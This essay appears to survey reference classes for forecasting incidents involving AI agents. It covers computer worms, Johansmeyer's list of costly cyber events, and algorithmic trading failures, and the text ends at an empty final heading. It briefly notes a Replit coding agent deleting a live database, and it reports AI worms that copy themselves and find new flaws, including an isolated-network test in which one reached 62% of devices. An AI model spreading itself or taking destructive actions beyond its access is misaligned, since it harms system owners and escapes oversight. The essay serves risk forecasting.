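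All of the worst events were wars, famines or epidemics. None of the many technologies people have invented had caused a catastrophe on that scale by itself, so Steinhardt asks whether a new technology shares a property with the things that did kill so many people, rather than raising his estimate just because it is new. Some of those things, such as large volcanic eruptions, were enormous from the start. Others grew because they could copy themselves, as diseases do, or because they involved many people acting together, as armies do. Engineered pathogens can copy themselves. AI systems can too, and they may also adapt quickly and coordinate with one another, so he expects AI to raise the rate of such catastrophes.

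He estimated the extra risk from AI at 10 percentage points over 25 years, based on his own judgment rather than the count. Looking only at catastrophes also can't show how often things with a dangerous property turn out to be harmless. Most diseases, for example, copy themselves but never kill close to 1% of humanity.

Steinhardt partly deals with this by studying species extinction as a second class and asking why it is rare. Most predators don't wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when prey become scarce. The exceptions tend to be predators that can live on several species and that arrive somewhere new, where the prey have no defences. A forecaster of AI agent incidents could take a similar precaution by counting all known worms, including those that soon stopped spreading, and then checking what the few large outbreaks had in common.

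Steinhardt also wondered whether calendar years were the right measure of exposure. The world economy has doubled about as many times since 1900 as it did in the 1,900 years before that. If risk grows with economic activity, there should now be far more catastrophes per decade than in the past. He doubted this but had not checked in detail. The same question about calendar years applies to agents, because their total activity may grow several times in a single year.

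*Base Rates and Reference Classes* uses as a warning an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance in 2016. The article put him in a class of candidates who "could never be president." None of them had ever won, so the base rate was 0%, and the writer raised it to 3% because Trump was polling well. But the class could contain only losers, because losing was part of its definition. A useful check is whether someone who did not know how the old cases ended could still sort them into the class. They could do this for "computer worms released since 1988" but not for "software scares that came to nothing."

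### Reference class tennis

Two people who disagree often each choose a reasonable class that happens to suit them. For example, someone who thinks AI agents are safe might compare them with earlier office software, while someone who is worried might compare them with the arrival of a new intelligent species. *The Outside View isn't magic* describes how such disputes turn into "reference class tennis", in which the two sides keep arguing over whether an example belongs in the class.

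*Inside outside view* summarises an argument between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson thinks people forecasting the distant future should look for a class of similar cases and avoid trying to picture what will happen. Experimental evidence supports distrusting mental pictures. Students who imagined in detail how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a control group expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before.

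Yudkowsky accepts those results but thinks they apply only when the new case differs from the old ones no more than the old ones differ from each other. This year's shopping, for example, is very like last year's. An AI agent would fail this test against every analog class. Worms, for instance, resemble one another far more than an agent resembles a worm. He would call the comparison an analogy and trust it much less. That seems right, and it is a good reason to put a wide range around any borrowed rate, but it leaves open what else a forecaster should start from.

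Fixing the list of classes before computing any rates makes it harder for forecasters to pick classes that give the answer they want. Two forecasters who disagree could agree on the list and record how each class did on the tests. This works less well if they already know roughly what the rates are, as specialists often do.

Simple classes also make it harder for forecasters to select the cases they like, because each extra condition in a definition is another chance to include those cases and exclude the rest. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* recommends the simplest class available, adjusted only for factors that are objective and obviously important, such as a president's age.

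The other common remedy is to use several classes. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023), Kahneman guessed that Flyvbjerg would recommend this too. If the classes agree, the forecast is probably about right. If they don't, the forecaster needs to think more. *Multitudinous outside views* adds that there is no single outside view, because somebody always has to decide which events are similar.

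Averaging several classes can also mislead if some are near-duplicates. Suppose three classes give yearly chances of 1%, 2% and 30%, for an average of 11%. Adding three close relatives of the first class, each at 1%, cuts the average to 6%, even though the forecaster has learned almost nothing. It is better to treat near-duplicates as one class. Similar rates across classes can also mislead if the classes share a fault. For example, if all of them omit hidden incidents, their rates may all be much too low.

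People can also invoke the "outside view" without using a reference class. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, complained that the term had come to cover trend extrapolation, deferring to experts, correcting for a supposed bias, and even the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The evidence for the outside view came from studies of reference classes, so it doesn't show that the other methods work. Kokotajlo wanted people to drop the phrase and name their method.

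Some readers disagreed with him. One had rarely seen the confusion and thought that most intellectuals still paid too little attention to past frequencies. Another expected people to keep doing the same things under the name "reference class forecasting". Even so, his advice is easy to apply to agent incidents. If someone says that an outbreak of self-copying agents is unlikely "on the outside view", we can ask which past cases they counted and how many there were.

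### How people decide whether an old incident applies

Companies face a small version of this problem when they release an AI product and want to know which earlier failures could happen to them. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that searches 2,034 recorded incidents for those most relevant to a given product, and reports how 21 graduate students and researchers used it. Twelve of them had three to five years' experience in AI. Each participant picked or invented a product and drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks. They then looked through the incidents the tool recommended and could revise the diagram.

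Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including clarity, rigour and confidence. The study had no control group, so spending up to two hours thinking about risk without the tool might have raised the ratings as much.

The participants' complaints about the tool are more useful here. The tool originally compared products and incidents on eight features, such as the type of technology and the kind of user. Participants also wanted to know what safeguards were in place, which country's laws applied, who could get hurt, and how a failure would spread. One pointed out that an incident about using people's data without permission might be irrelevant to a company that already had informed consent. Tang and colleagues added 13 features based on comments like these.

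They concluded that similarity is only a starting point, and that it is more important to explain why the same failure could happen in the new setting. For a digital wallet, the tool recommended an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. A wallet and a chatbot have little in common, but both hold private information that could be shown to the wrong person. A product built on the same technology as one that failed may be safe from that failure if a safeguard blocks one of the steps that led to it.

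The tool's own weights are quite different. A match in deployment setting, field of use or type of technology counted for more than twice as much as a match in failure mechanism, and speed of spread ranked 16th out of 21 features. This is weak evidence against testing for mechanism and speed, because the tool was trained to reproduce relevance scores from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and GPT-4o scored, among other things, how well the fields of use matched.

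GPT-4o also served as the judge. It rated the tool's recommendations above those of a simple text search in 86% of comparisons, and in 91% with the new features and new judging criteria. A human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of 50 sampled pairs. The study did not test whether the products later had the failures the tool ranked highest. So *RiskLens* is a good source of questions to ask about an analog class, but forecasters can't use it to determine which classes predict well.

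### The objection that AI risks have no reference class

Some critics think the search for a suitable comparison class is hopeless, at least for the largest risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can justify a probability of human extinction from AI. They see three possible ways to defend a probability to a sceptic: past frequencies, a reliable theory, or the forecaster's own judgment.

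Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past frequencies can't be used to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, because there is no reference class for an event so unlike any other. They describe this problem as a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of someone's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers are in the data, which the insurer can accept. Finding a suitable class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which looked unique in 2015, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the problem far worse for extinction from AI. People have compared it with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but they argue that none of these comparisons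 helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A theory can sometimes replace direct experience. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, so they can estimate the rate of huge impacts that nobody has seen. AI has no comparable theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

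A forecaster's good record would not show that their very small probability estimates are accurate. If one forecaster always gives the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1%, the second overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

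#### Their target is extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about extinction, but agent incidents are much closer to the insurable end of their scale. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reports a search of two public databases for failures involving AI agents, which kept 695 of 950 candidates. At least four agent break-ins are on record. Questions about agents can resolve within months, so forecasters can find out who is good at answering them, which is impossible with extinction.

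This reply works well for events that differ only slightly from recorded ones, such as an agent breaking into a different kind of company. It works less well for an agent that spreads widely, because the forecaster has to compare it to worms and guess how much the differences matter. The objection applies almost fully to an outbreak that brings down power grids across a continent. Past break-ins would be little help in estimating the probability of such an outbreak, and the scoring problem returns because that probability may be tiny.

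#### Decisions need some number

People who must act on a risk can't avoid putting some weight on it. Hickman (2024), a Metaculus employee, argues in the reply *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that critics who call a risk "negligible" are also making a forecast, but a vaguer one. Readers interpret such words very differently. Numerical forecasts also make changes in opinion visible. On Metaculus, the forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 stood at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides. The invasion began on 24 February. The example illustrates the benefit, but Hickman chose a case in which the forecast moved in the right direction, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

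Some institutions already demand numerical estimates for events without precedent. Carpenter and colleagues quote a US government request that asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb spreading radioactive caesium in central Atlanta. Estimating those losses is easier than estimating the likelihood of such an attack, but regulators will want both. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act asks developers to estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues note that the code doesn't define these methods, and that without numbers it is hard to compare safeguards or to set and enforce limits on risk.

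Needing a number doesn't make any particular number accurate, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept everything Hickman says about clear communication. They object only to basing public policy on such forecasts, because a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation. Their objection hardly applies to an insurer pricing cover for agent failures, or a company deciding how closely to watch its agents. A regulator has to meet a higher standard, and could go some way towards it by publishing the classes it used, their results on each test, and the range of rates they gave, so that people who disagree can see which step to dispute.

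#### A distant comparison beats none

In an essay for Metaculus, de Neufville, a superforecaster (someone who was among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments), argues more modestly that a distant comparison is still better than none, though he agrees that comparisons become less useful as the similarity falls. For example, a nuclear war would be unlike any earlier war but would probably escalate in similar ways.

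The main alternative to using comparison classes is to reason forward from causes, as people do when they see a car coming towards them. De Neufville thinks this may sometimes be forecasters' best option, but he also gives an example of it failing badly. The physicists who designed the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test assumed that only one form of the lithium in the bomb would add to the explosion. Another form reacted as well, and the blast was two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. The physicists were experts with a well-developed theory, which nobody has for AI agents.

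De Neufville is right as long as the forecaster treats the distant class as weak evidence. A forecaster can at least use a rate from computer worms to rule out some extreme answers and see which differences need an explanation. The comparison does harm when it makes people overconfident. For example, someone who reads "0.1% a year" in a table of chemical accidents may decide against precautions they might have taken if they had no idea how often agents will start to spread.

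## Computer worms as a comparison class

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer across a network without anyone clicking on anything, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*. Security writers also use the word for programs that email themselves to a victim's contacts, which usually need someone to open an attachment. With either kind, each infected computer goes on to infect others, so the number of infected computers can keep doubling until the vulnerable ones run out or people stop the worm. An AI agent that copied itself onto strangers' computers would spread the same way.

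*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes AI worms that people release on purpose from agents that start copying themselves on their own initiative. The frequency of past worms can help a forecaster estimate only the frequency of deliberate releases, but how far those worms spread can also help estimate how far an accidental outbreak would spread.

### The wait for the first serious worm

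In 1971 Bob Thomas, an engineer at the American firm BBN, wrote Creeper, a program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. It displayed a message and did no damage. Later that decade John Shoch and Jon Hupp, of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote programs that spread to idle office computers at night to share long calculations among them. One night a copy became corrupted, and by morning computers all over the building had crashed. Shoch and Hupp stopped the program with an emergency command they had built in. In December 1987 a German student's Christmas greeting program clogged IBM's internal network by forwarding itself to the contacts of everyone who ran it.

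On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the first worm to disrupt much of the internet. He apparently didn't mean to do any damage, but the worm kept reinfecting the same computers until they were too slow to use. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* credits the worm with making it clear that security norms and laws were needed.

The usual estimate is that the Morris worm infected 6,000 computers, or 10% of the internet. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later recalled that someone got this figure by guessing that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected a tenth of them. The true share could easily have been half or double that.

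The first serious worm therefore came 17 years after Creeper. The wait was longer if the threshold is based on cost. Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher at the University of Kent, starts his list of the costliest cyber events in 1998 and considers the Morris worm too small to matter economically. The first self-spreading program on his list is Melissa, from 1999, 28 years after Creeper.

By the end of 1987, there had been no serious worm for 17 years. If the yearly chance of one had been constant and above about 16%, so long a quiet spell would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. A forecaster counting in years could therefore have put the chance for 1988 at 16% or less.

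That estimate would have ignored how fast the network was growing. Mark Lottor's counts of internet hosts show 213 in August 1981, about 28,000 in December 1987 and 56,000 in October 1988. Measured in computer-years, the first ten months of 1988 had roughly as much exposure as all the earlier years since Creeper. By the same 5% standard, a clean record rules out only chances above 95% of an incident during the next equal amount of exposure, so the forecaster could have learned almost nothing from it about 1988. The accident at Xerox and the Christmas greeting were better evidence, because they showed that self-copying programs could already get out of control. A clean record for AI agents would be similarly weak evidence if most of their activity was in the past year.

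### From Code Red to the package worms

Later worms varied enormously in speed:

| Worm | Released | Reach | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | July 2001 | about 359,000 computers | under 14 hours |
| Slammer | January 2003 | at least 75,000 computers | most vulnerable computers within 10 minutes |
| Conficker | November 2008 | millions of computers | about two months |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | hundreds of thousands of computers | days |
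| NotPetya | June 2017 | victims in at least 65 countries | mostly within a day |

David Moore and colleagues estimated the figures for Code Red and Slammer by recording the worms' probes of unused internet addresses. The number of computers infected with Slammer at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Estimates of how many computers Conficker infected range from a few million to about 15 million, partly because some analysts counted internet addresses, which several computers can share.

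WannaCry could have gone much further. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) note that an accidental "kill switch" in the worm halted the attack after seven hours. They estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could plausibly have done around $100 billion of damage.

Since 2025, attackers have released worms that spread through npm, a public library of code that programmers install in their own software. These worms steal a programmer's passwords and access keys, use them to publish infected versions of that programmer's packages, and then infect the computers of people who install those packages. IT Pro's *Shai-Hulud malware is back with a vengeance* reports that the first wave of Shai-Hulud, the best known of these worms, reached 180 code repositories in September 2025. A second wave in November was much larger. CyberScoop reported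 almost 500 infected packages and more than 26,000 exposed repositories in under 24 hours.

Later waves were also fast. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, recorded attackers publishing 84 malicious files in six minutes on 11 May 2026, and by the end of the day the worm was in 169 npm packages. The worm's source code became public the next day, and copycats soon followed. In August a variant called ChainDrop infected more than 430 packages with a combined two billion installs a month, as Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported. On the same day TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave a figure three times as high. Neither article shows how many computers the worm infected, since the two billion installs are the packages' normal traffic. In September an older version of Shai-Hulud returned after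 111 days in just four package releases, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*

### Johansmeyer's list of costly events

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) provides the fullest public record of what such attacks cost. It lists 24 "cyber catastrophes" since 1998, defined as events that cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars and hit a significant number of victims. It excludes large losses at a single company, such as the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax.

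Johansmeyer's list has changed over time. In June 2024, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* put it at 21 events and losses of up to $310.4 billion. Later that year, *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* added four more, for a total of $326.4 billion. That would make 25, so he seems to have dropped one before publishing the latest list of 24. Its losses add up to about $356 billion, and part of the increase is inflation.

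Many of the 24 events did not involve worms. The four that Johansmeyer added in 2024 were a mass data theft through the file-transfer program MOVEit, attacks on the companies Change Healthcare and CDK, and a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike. Chernobyl (1998) was a virus that infected files, while Zeus and CryptoLocker did not copy themselves from victim to victim. Storm Worm, despite its name, mostly arrived as spam. Removing these eight leaves 16 self-spreading programs, including those that spread by email.

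| Period | All events | Per year | Self-spreading | Per year | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2004 | 14 | 2.0 | 13 | 1.9 | $293 billion |
| 2005–2016 | 4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | $40 billion |
| 2017–2025 | 6 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | $24 billion |
| Whole period | 24 | 0.9 | 16 | 0.6 | $356 billion |

The average of 0.6 worms a year does not describe any of the three periods well. All 13 of the early worms came between 1999 and 2004, and only three more (Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya) came in the next 21 years. A forecaster who used the overall average in 2005 would have expected about 12 over those 21 years. Johansmeyer's title refers to an "intensifying trend", but the four events behind it are not evidence about worms, because none of them spread by copying itself.

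The losses are fat-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events make up much of the total. SoBig (2003) and MyDoom (2004), which both spread by email, caused about $73 billion of damage each and together account for 41% of the total. The ten most costly events account for 90%. The average loss is $14.8 billion, but the median is about $5 billion. Slammer was by far the fastest worm on the list but caused only about $2 billion of damage, so speed did not determine cost.

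#### How reliable the losses are

The largest figures are also among the least reliable. Johansmeyer collected 93 estimates from 20 sources, many of them popular articles that list the "worst viruses ever" without explaining their numbers. Estimates for MyDoom ranged from $4 billion to $38.5 billion before adjusting for inflation, and he chose $38 billion. For Chernobyl he had only a range from $250 million to "several billion", and he describes his choice of $1 billion as "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". His figures for SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen, which make up 57% of the total, rely on or agree with estimates from mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear.

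Halstead and Righetti put the cost of WannaCry at about $1 billion, while Johansmeyer uses $4 billion before adjusting for inflation. If every figure on Johansmeyer's list were four times the true cost, only 13 of the 24 events would still meet the $800 million threshold. He reasonably argues that exaggeration would strengthen his main point that cyberattacks have cost much less than natural disasters. But a forecaster estimating a rate needs to know which events were large enough to count.

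#### What the threshold does to the rate

Raising the threshold from $800 million to $1 billion removes only two events, Sasser and CryptoLocker. A threshold of $10 billion leaves ten, or about one every three years, and only one of those, NotPetya, came after 2008. Johansmeyer didn't go below $800 million because smaller events attract too little attention for anyone to estimate their cost.

The recent rate of worms is much higher without a money threshold. There were at least seven waves of package worms between September 2025 and September 2026, roughly 50 times the rate of costly worms since 2005. One of these worms, IndonesianFoods, published 44,000 malicious packages. None of the seven waves is on Johansmeyer's list, which has no event later than 2024. The waves are not independent, because several reused the same code. Package worms are still a better match than Johansmeyer's list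 for a question with no damage threshold, such as Metaculus' on an AI that copies itself onto 50 devices.

### Why costly worms became rarer

Early worms often spread through flaws that the software's maker had already fixed, because many people never installed the fix. Automatic updates closed those gaps sooner, and in 2004 Microsoft began turning on the Windows firewall by default, which blocked many unwanted connections from other computers. Halstead and Righetti report that between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and states have been behind the recent major attacks.

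Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main obstacle to a very damaging worm is finding a flaw that lets it take over widely used software without any action by the user. WannaCry and NotPetya fit this explanation. Both used a powerful tool for breaking into Windows that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the tool in April 2017, and attackers had used it in both worms by the end of June. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many computers had not been patched.

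Attackers' motives probably changed too. Many early worm writers wanted attention or were experimenting. Criminals who want money usually prefer to hold one company to ransom or to stay hidden, for example by using the Zeus malware to steal bank passwords. A worm that spreads widely attracts investigators and may be hard to make money from.

Part of the decline may not be real. The mi2g estimates date from the early 2000s, and losses appear to fall when a source gives high figures for one period but not for later ones. This can't explain the whole decline, because a modern worm on the scale of MyDoom would be very hard to miss. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (Johansmeyer, 2026) leaves to future research why losses have fallen since 2008 and whether the fall will last.

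If costly worms became rare because few people could find the necessary flaws, AI models that find such flaws easily could make these worms common again, much as they were in the early 2000s. Easier access to flaws would matter less if the worms became rare mainly because criminals found better ways to make money.

### What carries over to AI agents

The most useful lesson from computer worms is probably that shared software helps them spread. Slammer spread so widely because thousands of organisations ran the same Microsoft database program, and ChainDrop began with one package that programmers downloaded about 127 million times a week. Many AI agents run on the same few models and tools, so one flaw could affect many of them at once.

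Worms also often spread further than their makers wanted, as the Morris worm and the much costlier NotPetya did. Russian military intelligence aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but only about $560 million of its roughly $10 billion in damage occurred there. It also reached Russian companies, including the energy firm Rosneft. Someone who releases an AI worm against one target may have just as little control over where it goes.

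The speed of past worms is a less reliable guide, because an AI worm has to run a model somewhere. Slammer was 376 bytes long, while even a small language model takes up several gigabytes, millions of times as much space. The worm must either carry the model or send requests to a computer that can run one. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect that a worm running on cheap household devices might take days to double. At three days per doubling, it would need about 17 days to grow from one device to 50. Defenders would have much more time than they had with Slammer, although Zhou and Freeman point out that there would be no central place to shut the worm down.

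The biggest difference is that an ordinary worm follows a fixed script. Once everyone has fixed the flaws it uses, it stops spreading. An AI worm could look for a different flaw on each computer, so a single fix might not stop it.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested an AI worm in an isolated network of 33 computers and other devices, after adding common weaknesses to each one. They let the worm run for seven days without human help and repeated the experiment 15 times. On average, it copied itself to 20.4 devices (62%), and the longest chain of copies went through seven generations.

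That is an average doubling time of about a day and a half, close to what Zhou and Freeman expect, although the worm must have slowed down as it ran out of new targets. The experiment shows that such a worm is possible, but not how fast it would spread in the real world, where many computers have no easy weakness and security staff may notice an intruder. However, the researchers deliberately did nothing to help the worm hide.

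### A rate for costly worms

A forecaster today should give most weight to the period since 2005, because earlier worms faced much weaker defences. Three worms in the 21 years to 2025 is about 0.14 a year. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.42 a year. WannaCry and NotPetya depended on the same leak, and treating them as one event would lower the estimate to about 0.10 a year.

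There are stronger reasons to adjust the rate upwards. Halstead and Righetti surveyed small groups of security experts and superforecasters, with 17 to 21 people answering each round. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they were asked to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers find the kind of flaw that WannaCry used. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model made rapid progress after the survey. Tripling the average rate for the period since 2005 gives about 0.4 a year, still below the average of 0.6 since 1998.

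A reasonable starting rate is therefore 0.15 worms a year that cost at least $800 million (range 0.03 to 0.6), which gives a 14% chance of at least one in a given year (range 3% to 45%). This rate covers worms of every kind, so a forecaster interested only in AI worms must also estimate what share of these worms will use AI. If the share were a quarter, the central estimate would fall to about a 4% chance per year, before it is combined with rates from other comparison classes.

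## Algorithmic trading failures as a comparison class

Trading software is a closer match than computer worms for an AI agent that never copies itself but does damage with access its owner gave it, as when the coding agent on Replit deleted a live database. Banks and brokers let programs buy and sell shares without a person approving each order. These programs handle real money, react faster than people can, and deal mostly with other programs. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) cites an estimate that algorithms handled 92% of the volume on US stock markets in 2019.

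Trading software can do harm in two ways. One firm's program may be faulty and place orders nobody at the firm wanted. Or many programs may each work as intended and still push prices to absurd levels by reacting to one another. These are best counted separately, because a firm can test its own program for faults but can't test how everyone else's programs will respond to it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

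Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The best account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets.

The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new scheme for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had written code to take part. The code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones, and a counter stopped it once the customer had all the shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked.

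In the last days of July 2012, a technician copied the new code onto only seven of Knight's eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. When the market opened, the seven servers handled orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. As a result, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

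Several ordinary safeguards could have stopped this much sooner:

- Knight did not compare the orders leaving the system with the orders going in.
- The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but going over the limit did not stop the trading.
- The main risk monitor sent no automatic alerts. It relied on someone watching a screen that did not show the limits and that lagged when trading was heavy.
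- Staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight also had a warning that morning, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled" between 8:01 and the start of trading at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once the trouble began, staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, but those servers then started running Power Peg too.

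Knight had a similar accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks left test data in a live system after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. The 2012 failure was new if described narrowly, since nobody had seen Power Peg run without its counter, but if it is described as faulty software sending unwanted orders, it had happened at the same firm ten months earlier at about a sixtieth of the cost.

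### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's British trading arm meant to sell $58 million of shares but made a typing error and created an order for $444 billion. According to the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake in European markets, and the FCA fined it £27.8 million.

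The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* explains why the controls let so much through. The order set off 711 alerts, but only 65 were "hard blocks", which a trader can't override, and the other 646 were pop-up warnings that were easy to click through. There was no hard block on the total value of an order, although a similar Citigroup desk in New York had one.

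This is a weaker example of software failure than Knight because a person made the original mistake. But the algorithm then began executing an order more than 3,000 times larger than the trader had intended. AI agents could fail in much the same way when someone gives them a badly mistaken instruction.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell about 900 points in less than five minutes, then regained most of the loss in the next fifteen. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) describes it as one of the most severe price drops in US stock market history.

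The official explanation comes from a joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures trading. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that follow the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

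That rule kept the company's sales to a small share of the market, which may have looked cautious, but it also made the algorithm sell faster when volume rose. Fast trading programs were raising the volume by buying contracts and quickly reselling them to each other. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's computer then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover.

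The selling had already spread to individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal. On this account, the crash could have happened without any program malfunctioning, so it may be what researchers of industrial disasters call a "normal accident".

Kirilenko and colleagues tested part of this explanation using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They identified 16 fast traders, the most active of the accounts that bought and sold all day without holding much. These traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000, and they responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. So a sudden change in their behaviour doesn't seem to have caused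 the crash, although they did sell about 2,000 contracts aggressively just before the pause, while prices were falling sharply.

#### The dispute over the cause

Nanex, a company that sells market data, rejected the official explanation. It argued that the mutual fund's algorithm did not push the price down because it only offered contracts and waited for buyers, and that most of its sales came after prices had hit bottom. Nanex blamed delays in price data, a flood of quotes, bad news from Greece and other E-mini sales. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study by Menkveld and Yueshen, which found that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best available price. This finding undermines Nanex's claim that the algorithm only waited for buyers, but it doesn't show that the fund's sales were enough to cause the crash.

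Market manipulation is another possible cause. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing.

The cause matters to a forecaster because careless large orders, data delays and manipulation probably happen at different rates. Experts disagreed about what caused the Flash Crash even though they had a record of every E-mini trade. Investigators of an incident involving agents at dozens of companies will usually have much less data.

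### The small price spikes behind a large crash

Far smaller events of a similar kind are common. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for very brief spikes and crashes. They counted cases where a price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or roughly 12 to 15 per trading day.

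Johnson and colleagues think that people lose their influence over prices at such speeds. Even a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. Programs that must act faster than this have to be simple, so fewer strategies are available and many programs use the same one. When they all buy or sell at once, the price jumps.

Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 small spikes by looking for a pattern in prices that several things can produce, so the spikes may not have the same cause as the one market-wide crash. The ratio of one crash to 18,520 spikes may therefore be misleading. A reliable ratio would be useful for AI agents, because minor failures are much easier to count than disasters.

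Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 of these price spikes from four turbulent months and blamed market rules. US shares trade on many exchanges at once, and an intermarket sweep order lets a trader run through all the offers on one exchange even when better prices are available on others. About 68% of the spikes began with such orders. Traders can use them both to buy and to sell, so they could cause spikes in either direction. This explanation is therefore compatible with Johnson and colleagues' earlier argument that a rule about falling prices couldn't be responsible, since upward and downward spikes were about equally common.

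*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) reports 5,529 spikes among S&P 500 companies in 2007 and 2008. In nearly 60% of them, a single order that a person could have placed moved the price by at least 0.5%. If the same share applied to all 18,520 events, at most about 7,500 would be good candidates for a chain reaction among programs. Braun and colleagues could not follow the sequence of events as closely as they wanted because their data recorded times only to the nearest second.

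A share's price also jumps more easily when fewer orders are waiting to be filled. In 2008, Goldman Sachs shares had 124 price spikes, while Apple's, which had many more orders waiting at each price, had nine.

The monthly number of small spikes was also a poor warning of the Flash Crash. Golub and colleagues counted 2,919 in October 2008, during the financial crisis, but only 491 in May 2010, when the crash happened.

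### Whether safeguards made failures rarer

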